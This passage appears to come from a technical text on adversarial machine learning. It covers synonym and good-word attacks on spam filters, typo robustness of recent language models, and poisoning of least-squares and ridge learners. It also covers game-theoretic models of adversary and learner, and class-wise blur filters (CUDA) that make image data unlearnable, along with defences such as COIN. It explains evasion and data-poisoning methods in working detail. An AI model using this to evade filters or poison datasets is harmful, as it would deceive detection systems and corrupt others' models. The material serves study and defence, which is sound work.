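Li and Vorobeychik's simpler defence, equivalence-based classification, replaces each class of interchangeable features with a single feature. The designer divides the vocabulary into classes, adds up the word frequencies in each class, and trains an ordinary classifier on the totals. With a linear classifier, this is the same as requiring equal weights within each class, so replacing a word with another from the same class doesn't change the classifier's output.

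If features record only whether a word is present, equal weights do not always keep the score the same after a substitution. When an email contains both "free" and "complimentary" and the spammer replaces "free" with "complimentary", the email has one fewer word present, so its score changes. For such data, Li and Vorobeychik use a class feature that records whether any member of the class is present, and the substitution does not change its value.

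On the Enron emails, this defence often beat two versions of an earlier game-based method. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where even an ordinary SVM had a fairly low error rate. Merging words discards information, as in the hotel example, so how well the defence works depends on the data.

The second defence lets the learner decide how far to equalise the weights. Li and Vorobeychik model a Stackelberg game, in which the learner commits to a linear classifier and the attackers then respond. The learner minimises

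α · (hinge losses on legitimate emails) + (1 − α) · (hinge losses on spam after the attackers respond) + λ Σ |wⱼ|,

where α sets the relative importance of the two kinds of error. They turn this into a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints but requires some variables to be whole numbers. Here, variables equal to 0 or 1 pick each attacker's cheapest successful message. If that message is over budget, the program uses the original one.

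Written out in full, the program needs a number of constraints proportional to m·2ⁿ for m spam messages and n features. With 30 features, 2ⁿ is already more than a billion. The method therefore generates constraints only as it needs them:

1. Group the spam messages into about 100 clusters and let the average of each cluster stand for one attacker.
2. Start with a short list of random attack messages.
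3. Solve the program for the best weights against the attacks on the list.
4. Compute each attacker's response to those weights and add any new attack messages to the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new attacks appear.

This method had lower error than an SVM and both versions of the earlier game-based method on all three datasets. In the 2018 paper, it also outperformed an SVM that penalises its largest weight, which is the penalty that matches a distance-based attacker. When Li and Vorobeychik allowed the attacker more queries, the solution used more features. The simulated attackers in these tests followed the same model as those in training, which favours the method.

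Its main weakness is that it can handle only a small number of features. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, put the limit at 10 to 30, far fewer than a normal spam filter uses. On Enron data with 30 features, they nearly matched its performance in much less time by repeatedly adding successful evasions to the training data.

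### Adding good words

A spammer can also leave the suspicious words in place and add words typical of legitimate mail. This affine manipulation, x → x + b, changes a linear filter's score by w·b. Giving synonyms equal weights does not prevent it. If the features record only whether each word is present, adding a word already in the message has no effect. The map is still affine, x → Ax + b with A = I − diag(b), where b has a 1 for each added word and 0 elsewhere, and diag(b) is the diagonal matrix with b on its diagonal.

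Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words such an attack requires. They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (also known as logistic regression), on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, using almost 290,000 features. They set both filters to block 10 per cent of the mail labelled legitimate, though the true error may be lower because users sometimes mislabel messages. The table gives the estimated number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

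| What the attacker has | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections of text, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because many spammers were already adding them. Common English words worked, but it took roughly 850 or more to get half of the blocked spam through.

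Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes, but an attacker who could send test messages could defeat it more easily. On a comparable scale, its most negative weight was almost five times as large as that of naive Bayes, so its best good word helped the spammer far more. A stronger penalty on large weights raised the number of words the attacker needed by 60 to 100 per cent, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

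Added words could never lower the score of a filter with no negative weights, but such a filter could not count "meeting" as evidence that an email is legitimate. Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defence. Their attacks that used test messages reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63 and almost 100 per cent, and retraining on attacked messages brought both filters back to about their original level against the same attacks.

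### Substitution in a sequence of words

Word counts ignore order, but language models read a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One can write the text as a matrix S with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a single 1 in the column of the token at that position. With the vocabulary "free", "complimentary" and "meeting", the text "free meeting free" is

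S = [1 0 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0].

The substitution matrix T = [0 0 0; 1 1 0; 0 0 1] from the word-count example also works here. Multiplying each row by it gives

STᵀ = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 0 1 0],

which is "complimentary meeting complimentary". Adding up the rows gives the word counts, which change from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 1), just as T changes them.

A language model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. If the embeddings are the rows of a table E, the model receives SE for the original text and STᵀE for the altered one. Substituting tokens therefore has the same effect as replacing E with TᵀE. If TᵀE = E, the interchangeable tokens have identical embeddings, so no later layer, even a non-linear one, can distinguish them. This extends the immunity condition from linear classifiers to whole language models. But a model with identical embeddings for "free" and "complimentary"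 could not distinguish "feel free" from "feel complimentary".

A careful spammer would replace "free" in "free gift" but not in "feel free". This choice depends on the neighbouring words. No vocabulary matrix can express it, even one chosen for a single text, because both occurrences of "free" have the same row in S and the matrix must map equal rows to equal rows.

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of replacing tokens. In one, they swapped part of the vocabulary one-to-one, so that "school" might become "apple" everywhere. This swap is a shared permutation matrix, which a reader could in principle undo. In the other, they drew a new random replacement each time a token appeared. They then gave language models solved examples in the altered text and asked for the next answer.

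On Amazon reviews with 60 per cent of the vocabulary affected, Llama 3.1 8B, given 20 solved examples, classified 72.3 per cent correctly under the fixed rule and 64.7 per cent under random replacement. With 50 examples, the figures were 82.6 and 72.5 per cent. Accuracy was also higher under the fixed rule for most other combinations of model and dataset, though often by only a few points. The models had partly learned to reverse the shared matrix from the examples.

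### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent language models still lose accuracy when a few words contain small errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 10 per cent of the words in questions from four reasoning benchmarks. Neighbouring-key typos reduced GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent with its reasoning mode off. The drop was larger with high reasoning effort, from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent. Swapping adjacent letters reduced the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 84.5 to 56.9 per cent.

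A misspelt word often splits into several rare tokens, so one row of S becomes several. A vocabulary matrix cannot describe this because it maps each token to one token. Adding fillers such as "um" had almost no effect, unlike adding the good words that defeat spam filters. But Zhu and colleagues did not choose the fillers to mislead the model, and their typos were random, so a deliberate attacker might do more damage.

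Rewording a whole question usually lowers a model's score less than typos do. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest drop that each type of change caused, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos, altered spacing and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by about 9.3. Paraphrases lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their wording.

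In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a test of a language model that marks student answers, replacing individual words with synonyms reduced reliability more than typos did. Some of the replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so some of the lower marks were justified. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports that classifiers of medical articles got steadily worse as the share of replaced terms rose from 30 to 100 per cent. Training for robustness slowed the decline.

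Average results like these cannot rule out a damaging substitution that nobody tried. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) instead certifies that a classifier's answer stays the same for every permitted combination of synonyms. Each word may become any of its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space, independently of the other words. A text of 20 words with eight synonyms each has 9²⁰ possible versions, about 12 billion billion.

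Their training method limits both how fast the output changes as the embeddings change and how much that rate varies. This bounds the effect of every permitted substitution without testing each one. On a dataset of Yahoo texts, they certified correct answers for 90.7 per cent of examples, about 23 per cent more than with an earlier method that limits only the rate of change. They derived the bounds for two older kinds of neural network, LSTMs and convolutional networks, so the guarantee does not extend to models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

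## When the learner retrains on manipulated data

Retraining on attacked messages brought Lowd and Meek's spam filters back to about their original performance. A learner can recover fully from some linear manipulations by retraining, even if it never finds out which matrix the adversary used, but no retraining can repair the damage from others. The outcome depends on whether the matrix is invertible and on whether it changes all the data, only the training data, or only one class.

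### One invertible matrix for all the data

Suppose every example, in training and at test time, passes through the same invertible matrix A. The data matrix X becomes XAᵀ, and least squares looks for weights v that minimise

‖XAᵀv − y‖².

With u = Aᵀv, this is ‖Xu − y‖², the original problem, and its solution is the original weight vector w. Because A is invertible, exactly one v gives Aᵀv = w, namely v = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. A manipulated test example then scores

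(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ax) = w·(A⁻¹Ax) = w·x,

so every prediction is the same as before.

For example, the matrix [1 0; 1 1] adds one "meeting" for every "free". On the three emails from the earlier example, retraining changes the least-squares weights from (0.56, −0.32) to (0.88, −0.32). Email 1, which has changed from (3, 1) to (3, 4), still scores exactly what it did before, 1.35. Under the old weights, its score would have dropped to 0.38.

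The proof requires only that the loss depend on the data through the scores, so it also covers the hinge loss with no penalty on the weights. A learner with an unpenalised offset can also undo the addition of a fixed vector.

### Why ridge regression is more fragile

Ridge regression adds the penalty λ‖v‖², which in terms of u is λ‖A⁻ᵀu‖². Setting the derivatives to zero gives

XᵀXu + λ(AᵀA)⁻¹u = Xᵀy,

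while the original ridge weights w satisfy XᵀXw + λw = Xᵀy. The vector w solves both equations exactly when (AᵀA)⁻¹w = w, or equivalently

AᵀAw = w.

Any w can be the ridge solution for some data. For example, if X = I, the labels (1 + λ)w produce it. A matrix A that leaves ridge predictions unchanged for all data must therefore satisfy AᵀA = I. Since ‖Ax‖² = x·(AᵀAx), the matrices that satisfy this are exactly those that preserve lengths, such as rotations and coordinate swaps.

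Other invertible matrices can harm the learner. Suppose the adversary divides every count of "free" by 10 in both the training and test data, and λ = 2. To compensate fully, the learner would need a weight ten times as large, which would make the penalty on that weight a hundred times as large. In terms of the original counts, the weights change from (0.41, −0.17) to (0.02, 0.08), and the filter now marks all three emails as spam, including the legitimate one. Multiplying the counts of "free" by 10 instead weakens the penalty on that feature and gives (0.51, −0.23), which is closer to the least-squares weights.

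A learner can prevent this by standardising the data first. Farokhi (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, multiplies the data by a matrix computed from their covariance, which makes the features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. If the learner recomputes that matrix after the manipulation, the result is the standardised original data multiplied by a length-preserving matrix, so ridge regression makes the same predictions as it would without the manipulation. If the manipulation only rescales features, dividing each feature by its standard deviation is enough.

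### Changing only the training data

If the adversary can reach only the training data, least squares still learns A⁻ᵀw, but the test examples are clean. A test example x then scores

(A⁻ᵀw)·x = w·(A⁻¹x).

The retrained model makes the same prediction for x as the original model would have made for A⁻¹x. Poisoning least squares with A is therefore equivalent to evading the original model with A⁻¹.

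Suppose the adversary multiplies the count of "free" by 10 in the training emails. The weight of "free" falls to a tenth of its value, and the weights become (0.056, −0.32). The filter now scores a clean email as if it contained a tenth as many mentions of "free":

| Clean email | Label | Score as | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | +1 | (0.3, 1) | 1.35 | −0.16 |
| (0, 2) | −1 | (0, 2) | −0.65 | −0.65 |
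| (2, 2) | +1 | (0.2, 2) | 0.47 | −0.54 |

Both spam emails now pass the filter. No label has changed, and the model fits its training data as well as before, so a test on held-out emails from the same poisoned collection would not reveal the problem. Comparing the average count of "free" in the training data with the average in new mail would reveal it.

When the learner retrains, the effect of a manipulation can be much larger than the change in the matrix. If ‖A − I‖ is at most ε, with ε below 1, then A⁻¹ can differ from the identity by up to ε/(1 − ε). This bound is only 0.11 for ε = 0.1, but it is 9 for ε = 0.9. For example, shrinking a feature to a tenth of its value during training, which corresponds to ε = 0.9, is equivalent to multiplying it by 10 at test time.

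### What no learner can recover

When a non-invertible matrix maps two inputs to the same point, any classifier, linear or not, must give both the same label. The matrix [1 1; 1 1] maps both (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (4, 4). If (3, 1) is spam and (1, 3) is legitimate, and the two are equally common, every classifier gets at least half of them wrong.

The lost information may not matter for the task. A linear learner can still reproduce its original scores if some v satisfies Aᵀv = w, which is possible exactly when w is perpendicular to the null space of A. For example, deleting a feature whose weight was already zero does no harm. For the three emails, the least-squares weights are not perpendicular to the null direction (1, −1), so merging the two counts removes information the model used. The emails become (4, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and a linear classifier without an offset gives all three the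 same sign. A classifier with an offset can still separate them, because the legitimate email happens to contain fewer words.

If the matrix changes only the training data, the information is still there at test time, but the learner has not learned to use it. After the adversary deletes "free" from the training emails, ridge regression gives the word a weight of zero, so its count in a clean email has no effect on the prediction.

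### Changing only one class

If A applies only to spam, the learner cannot undo it by applying A⁻¹, because it would first have to know which messages are spam. Invertibility does not protect the learner, since an invertible map can move one class exactly onto the other.

For a single feature, let the good class follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g, and the bad class one with μ_b and σ_b. The invertible affine map

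x → μ_g + (σ_g/σ_b)(x − μ_b)

gives the bad class the same distribution as the good one. With several features, the adversary replaces the factor σ_g/σ_b by an invertible matrix that turns the covariance of the bad class into that of the good class. Such a matrix always exists if both covariance matrices are invertible. No classifier can then tell the classes apart, and its error rate is at least the share of the rarer class.

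Without the added vector, the adversary can only multiply a feature by T, which scales its mean and standard deviation by the same factor (for positive T). The two classes can therefore coincide only if they already had the same ratio of mean to standard deviation.

### A game in which the adversary moves first

Complete disguise may not be worth the effort. Malware that sends spam from an infected computer can avoid detection by sending almost nothing, but then it earns almost nothing. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, use this trade-off to predict how well a classifier will work in the long run. Unlike the feature-deletion game, theirs does not assume that the adversary's gain equals the learner's loss. It has two steps:

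1. The adversary chooses a transformation T and applies it to the bad class.
2. The learner observes the transformed data and fits the best classifier of a fixed type.

The adversary anticipates the learner's response when choosing T. Let W(T) be the average profit per bad object when the learner responds to T as well as it can, counting a blocked object as zero. The adversary picks the T with the highest W(T). This choice and the learner's response form an equilibrium of a Stackelberg game in which the adversary moves first, the reverse of the order in Li and Vorobeychik's game.

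In the one-feature experiments, T is a number that multiplies the feature. A bad object that passes earns

max(1 − a|Tx − x|, 0),

where the penalty a is the profit lost per unit of change. The learner uses a Bayes classifier, which knows both distributions and gives each object the label with the lower expected cost. When both kinds of error cost the same, it blocks an object if p_b f_b > p_g f_g, where f_b and f_g are the densities of the two classes at that point and p_b and p_g are their shares of the population.

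This game is easy to solve when the classes are Gaussian. If the bad class has mean μ and variance σ², the transformed class is Gaussian with mean Tμ and variance T²σ², so its density has an explicit formula for every T. The classifier's boundaries solve a quadratic equation, and W(T) is an integral over one variable. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues could therefore try a fine grid of values for T.

#### The effect of the penalty

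The good class is N(5, 0.64) and makes up 65 per cent of the population, and the bad class is N(1, 0.36). Before any attack, the classes hardly overlap, and the classifier's error rate is 0.0022 when both errors cost the same. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues plot the equilibrium for penalties from 0 to 0.7. Solving the same equations numerically gives these approximate values for equal costs:

| Penalty a | Equilibrium T | Error rate | Profit per bad object |
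|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Even with no penalty, the adversary does not choose T = 5, which would match the two means, because it would also raise the standard deviation of the bad class from 0.6 to 3, compared with 0.8 for the good class. Many bad objects would then fall outside the range of normal values. At T = 4, about 45 per cent of bad objects pass the retrained classifier, compared with about 71 per cent that would have passed the original one, but the error rate is still far above its original level.

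A small penalty cuts the adversary's profit but barely changes its behaviour. The error rate drops sharply only once the penalty exceeds about 0.2. Slightly raising the penalty for faking a feature may therefore not reduce the error rate.

The learner is more cautious about blocking when blocking a good object costs more than passing a bad one. At cost ratios of two and ten, the error rate before the attack rises to 0.0027 and 0.0041 respectively. The error rate and the adversary's profit at equilibrium are also higher. With no penalty and a cost ratio of ten, about 64 per cent of bad objects pass, and the error rate is about 0.225. With a high cost ratio, the adversary also begins to reduce T at lower penalties. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues warn against reading a T close to 1 as a success for the learner, since the adversary may have little need to change objects that the classifier already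 passes.

Restricting the adversary to multiplication protects the learner considerably. The affine map x → 1.33x + 3.67 would give the bad class the same distribution as the good one. The Bayes classifier would then label every object good, since good objects are more common. At a penalty of 0.1, the adversary's payoff would be about 0.60 per bad object, twice as much as under the best multiplier.

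In another experiment, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues chose distributions that a multiplier can match exactly. The bad class is N(0.36, 0.88), and multiplying by T = 0.6 gives it the good class's distribution, N(0.216, 0.3168). The classes are equally large, both types of error are weighted equally, and the penalty is zero. At exactly T = 0.6 the classifier passes everything, but at nearby values it still blocks many bad objects, so a random search would probably miss the exact equilibrium and greatly underestimate the error.

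#### Features that are present or absent

Many spam features record only whether something, such as a blacklisted address, is present. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues consider one that appears in 80 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of legitimate mail, where spam makes up 80 per cent of all mail. The adversary removes it from a fraction T of the spam that has it. If blocking a legitimate email is three times as bad as passing a spam email, the equilibrium is T = 19/32. If the adversary removed the feature more often, the classifier would block mail without the feature too, and so would block all mail. If blocking a legitimate email is six times as bad, the adversary chooses T = 13/16, the smallest value at which the classifier passes all mail.

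### Many features and loan applications

With several features, the distributions stay Gaussian under any matrix, but W(T) becomes an integral over many variables. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues restrict T to diagonal matrices and approximate the equilibrium by choosing the best multiplier for each feature separately. They applied this method to all 31 subsets of five features, with a bad class that made up 30 per cent of the population. One pair of features had the second-lowest error rate of the ten pairs before the attack, at 2.3 per cent, and the highest after it, at 29.7 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that would result from passing everything. With all five features, the rate rose from 0.6 to 6.1 per cent.

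These figures are rough. In one two-feature test, the approximation gave an error rate of 3.4 per cent at equilibrium, while the exact value was 5.6 per cent. The main finding also holds in an example solved directly: a feature's accuracy before an attack is a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards. Of three single features, the one that separated the classes best at first had the highest error at equilibrium, because there was no penalty for changing it. The feature with the heaviest penalty did not have the lowest error.

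In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, an early version of this work, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton allowed full 6-by-6 matrices, which can mix features. With equal costs, the adversary's profit per bad object rose from 0.19 to 0.50 without a penalty, but only to 0.20 with a penalty of 0.2. The search was random and covered only matrices with entries between −1 and 1, so it may have missed stronger attacks.

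The case study uses 5,850 applications to the online lender Lending Club, where applicants may misstate their income or other details. The study groups the features into levels, and the adversary moves a fraction of bad applicants from one level to another. This too is a matrix multiplication, applied to the vector of shares at each level.

| Scenario | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No manipulation | 90.0% |
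| Manipulation costs nothing | 61.5% |
| Five of the features cost $500 per level to change | 72.3% |

Penalties between $300 and $600 gave similar results. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues conclude that the lender doesn't need to prepare for the worst case. However, they created part of the bad class themselves by taking applications that had been removed from the site, cutting the stated income to a third and making the credit details worse, so the accuracy without manipulation partly reflects those changes.

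### How much the assumptions matter

The game assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs. A lender can estimate what it costs to improve a credit score, but a spam filter's operator can only guess how much misspelling an offer reduces the spammer's sales. In the one-feature experiment, raising the penalty from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the equilibrium error from 17 to 9 per cent, so a modest mistake about the penalty can badly distort the forecast. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) describes a model by Liu and Chawla that requires knowledge only of the adversary's payoffs. It also covers games in which the adversary may be one of several types and the learner does not know which.

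Payoffs may also change in response to the classifier. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) assumes that the learner's current decisions affect future manipulation costs in uncertain ways, since lax oversight can make cheating easier. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) models manipulators using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, instead of assuming that they maximise profit. It proves that an equilibrium still exists under fairly mild conditions, such as continuous payoffs.

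#### Who moves first

The learner also has to observe the transformation before responding, which is plausible for a filter that retrains often on labelled mail. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order of moves depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a filter retrains every few hours and spammers adjust once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter's response, as in the game above. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammers respond to it instead. In one logistic regression setting, both sides do better when the learner adapts faster.

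Xi's *A Game Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Machine Learning* compares the two orders of play for attackers who move their objects towards the centre of the normal data. A defender that moves first accepts a smaller region as normal and faces strong attacks, while one that responds to the attackers accepts a larger region and faces mild attacks.

In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues let the learner move first and assume that an adversary with several equally good attacks uses the one that hurts the learner most. An earlier model by Brückner and Scheffer avoided such ties by assuming that the adversary prefers the smallest change. On spam and fake reviews, Benfield and colleagues predicted later data more accurately without that assumption.

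In Farokhi's model, the learner and the adversary each choose the best response to the other, and neither moves first. The adversary changes only the positive class, replacing each data point x with Ax plus Gaussian noise, with a limit on the average squared change. The learner fits a linear classifier that must keep false alarms below a set rate. Farokhi tested this on health data from 70,000 people, with an adversary who wants people with heart disease to pass as healthy, for example to get life insurance. Without manipulation, the classifier missed 20 per cent of the people with heart disease. It missed 98 per cent when it did not respond to the attack and 63 per cent at equilibrium, so the learner's response reversed less than half of the increase.

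#### Other types of classifier

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues keep the type of classifier fixed because switching is expensive. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, add that a learner who is unhappy with the equilibrium can change the game by choosing other features, raising penalties or switching to another algorithm. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, allow every possible classifier, let both players move at once and limit neither to linear choices. They find that the defender must choose at random among several classifiers, each of which blocks behaviour that would earn an attacker more than some threshold. The attacker does best by imitating only the most profitable kinds of normal behaviour, and so copies part of the normal class's distribution instead of moving the whole bad class onto it.

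## Class-wise matrices that make training data unlearnable

An adversary who can change only the training data can transform each class with its own matrix. A model trained on this data may learn to recognise the matrices, which are absent from the clean data it later has to classify. Researchers call the altered data unlearnable because models fit it well but perform poorly on other data.

The publisher of unlearnable data may be a saboteur or someone protecting their own photographs. Sadasivan and colleagues mention a company that trained a commercial face recognition system on more than three billion images, collected from the internet without consent. People who object could alter their photographs before posting them, so that the images still look normal but are useless for training. Most papers call the publisher the attacker and the person who trains on the data the defender, even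 when the publisher is protecting their own data. In *Learnability Lock* (2022), the class-wise transformations are invertible, so the owner can restore the data for authorised users.

### One blur filter per class

Sadasivan and colleagues call their method CUDA, for convolution-based unlearnable dataset. It has four steps:

1. For each class, draw a small square filter using a secret random seed. One weight, in a random position, equals 1, and the others lie between 0 and a blur parameter p.
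2. Blur every training image with the filter for its class.
3. Divide each image by its brightest value, so that all pixels stay between 0 and 1.
4. Publish the images with their correct labels and delete the originals.

Since a blur is a matrix multiplication, the second step applies one matrix per class. A larger p makes the data harder to learn from but the blur easier to see. For the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, Sadasivan and colleagues used 3-by-3 filters and p = 0.3. For ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of 224-by-224-pixel images, they used 9-by-9 filters and p = 0.06. CUDA doesn't require training a network, so processing CIFAR-10 took about 11 seconds. REM, an earlier method that adds optimised noise, took 22.6 hours.

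They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and tested it on clean images:

| Dataset | Accuracy after clean training | After training on CUDA | After adversarial training on CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 18.5% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 12.7% | 34.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.7% | 9.0% | 38.7% |

The blur removes little information. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with every image blurred by the same filter still classified 90.5 per cent of clean images correctly. The damage comes from the differences between the filters. The model trained on CUDA classified 99.9 per cent of test images correctly when each was blurred with its own class's filter, but only 2.5 per cent when each was blurred with the next class's filter.

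Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, repeated this test and got 93.2 and 6.4 per cent. When they applied a randomly chosen class filter to each test image, accuracy was 14.9 per cent, not far above the 10 per cent expected from a model that uses only the filter. Their model had mostly learned to identify the blur and ignore the object.

CUDA needs to cover nearly all of the training data to reduce a model's accuracy much. With 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 blurred and 20 per cent clean, ResNet-18 reached 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.3 per cent when trained on the clean part alone. A saboteur who controls only part of a dataset therefore achieves little. The result is better for owners who want to make their own images useless to scrapers, because the blurred images added only 1.3 points, though they added about 5 with adversarial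 training.

### How the classes come to differ in covariance

Sadasivan and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model that has two equally common classes and d pixels in a row. A clean example x of class y, which is +1 or −1, has the normal distribution N(yμ, I), so it equals yμ plus independent noise of variance 1 in each pixel. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of μ·x and is right with probability Φ(‖μ‖), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For ‖μ‖ = 2, that is 97.7 per cent.

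The matrix A_y has 1 on the diagonal, a_y directly beside it and 0 elsewhere. It moves the class average from yμ to yA_yμ. It also transforms the noise, whose covariance changes from I to A_yA_yᵀ, so the class now has the distribution

N(yA_yμ, A_yA_yᵀ).

If the two filters differ, so do the two covariance matrices. Write A₊ and A₋ for the matrices of the two classes. The best classifier for the blurred data answers +1 when

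xᵀ(A₋⁻² − A₊⁻²)x + 2μ·(A₋⁻¹ + A₊⁻¹)x + 2 ln(det A₋/det A₊) > 0.

The first term compares how much the example varies in different directions. If the filters are equal, this term is zero and the classifier is linear. Otherwise, it can outweigh the second term, which contains the real difference between the classes.

Suppose d = 100 and the publisher blurs only class +1, with a = 0.3. The blur multiplies the smoothest pattern of pixels by about 1.6 and the roughest, in which neighbouring pixels alternate, by about 0.4. The variance along the roughest pattern is then about 0.16 in class +1 and 1 in class −1, so the classifier treats roughness as evidence for −1.

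But clean examples of both classes have a variance of 1 in every direction, so this classifier treats them all as unblurred examples of class −1. Let μ have length 2 and lie along the smoothest pattern. Clean examples of class +1 then have an average score of about −58, with a standard deviation of about 31, so the classifier almost always assigns them to class −1. Its accuracy is close to 50 per cent on clean data, although it classifies more than 99 per cent of the blurred data correctly. If the publisher had blurred both classes with the same filter, accuracy on clean data would have stayed at 97.7 per cent.

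The damage grows with the number of pixels, because every rough pattern adds a little evidence for the wrong answer. With only two pixels, a similar attack does almost no harm.

Sadasivan and colleagues also state a theorem that gives an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy on clean data, but the printed formula cannot be right in general. As the two filters become equal, the bound tends to zero, while the true accuracy stays above 50 per cent. The calculation above uses only the distributions and the decision rule.

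### Why defences against small noise failed

Most earlier unlearnable data contained small added perturbations, and the usual defence was adversarial training. At each step, this method perturbs every training image slightly, in the way that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the result. If the publisher's signal is small, these perturbations can cancel it or make it look like the signal of another class. Against three methods that add noise, adversarial training raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 13–23 per cent to about 88–89 per cent.

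Blurring changes an image by much more. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that CUDA's change to a CIFAR-10 image had an average length of 6.63, compared with 0.99 to 1.72 for six other methods. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the adversarial training in the table above could change a pixel by only 4/255, or about 0.016. Allowing larger perturbations did not solve the problem. Accuracy fell to 19.3 per cent at 16/255, and the best result under any limit that Sadasivan and colleagues tried was 51.2 per cent.

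Two other defences targeted the blurring. The first blurred the training images again with random filters, and accuracy stayed below 14 per cent. A second blur B turns the class matrices into BA₊ and BA₋, which still differ if B is invertible. In the other defence, the model learned deblurring filters for each class during adversarial training, and accuracy reached 38 to 46 per cent.

A defender who obtained some of the original images could do much better. A 3-by-3 filter has only nine weights, while one 32-by-32 image provides about a thousand equations per colour channel, so a single original and its blurred version are usually enough to calculate the filter for a class, apart from rounding errors. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that such leaks would defeat CUDA, which is why the publisher should delete the originals. *BridgePure* (2024) shows that a defender with a small number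 of leaked pairs can train a generative model to remove this kind of protection without knowing how it works.

### Replacing one matrix per class with random ones

Li and colleagues developed a defence that needs no original images. Their idea is to give each image its own random matrix on top of the class matrix, so that the matrices no longer reveal the class. They define two measures for this:

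- Inconsistency within a class is the variance of each matrix entry across the examples of that class, averaged over all entries and classes. For a blur with one filter per class it is zero.
- Consistency between classes is the cosine similarity of the two classes' average matrices, with each matrix written out as a long vector. It equals 1 when one average is a positive multiple of the other.

In simulations with the Gaussian model, raising either measure while holding the other fixed improved accuracy on clean data. The values are harder to interpret on their own, because in the example with a = 0 and a = 0.3, the two matrices have a similarity of 0.92, yet the classifier is almost useless on clean data.

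The random matrix is a version of the half-pixel shift matrix shown earlier, with a different random shift in each row. For row i, the defender draws a number s between −α and α and splits it into a whole number m, rounded down, and a remainder r. The new pixel is

(1 − r) · (pixel i + m) + r · (pixel i + m + 1),

with the same wrap-around at the ends. For example, s = 1.3 gives m = 1 and r = 0.3, so the new pixel takes 70 per cent of its value from the next pixel and 30 per cent from the one after that. The varying shifts break up the regular pattern of the blur. With α = 2, the random matrices raise the similarity between the class averages in the example from 0.92 to more than 0.99.

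The version for real images, called COIN, shifts every pixel by a random amount horizontally and vertically and interpolates between four neighbours. A larger α destroys more of the blur but also more of the picture, and Li and colleagues found that α = 2 worked best. The table shows accuracy on clean images after training on CUDA, averaged over four networks. ImageNet-20 is a smaller set of 64-by-64-pixel images.

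| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.9% | 47.0% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.4% | 33.9% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet-20 | 37.5% | 52.5% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 22.6% | 36.6% | 37.5% |

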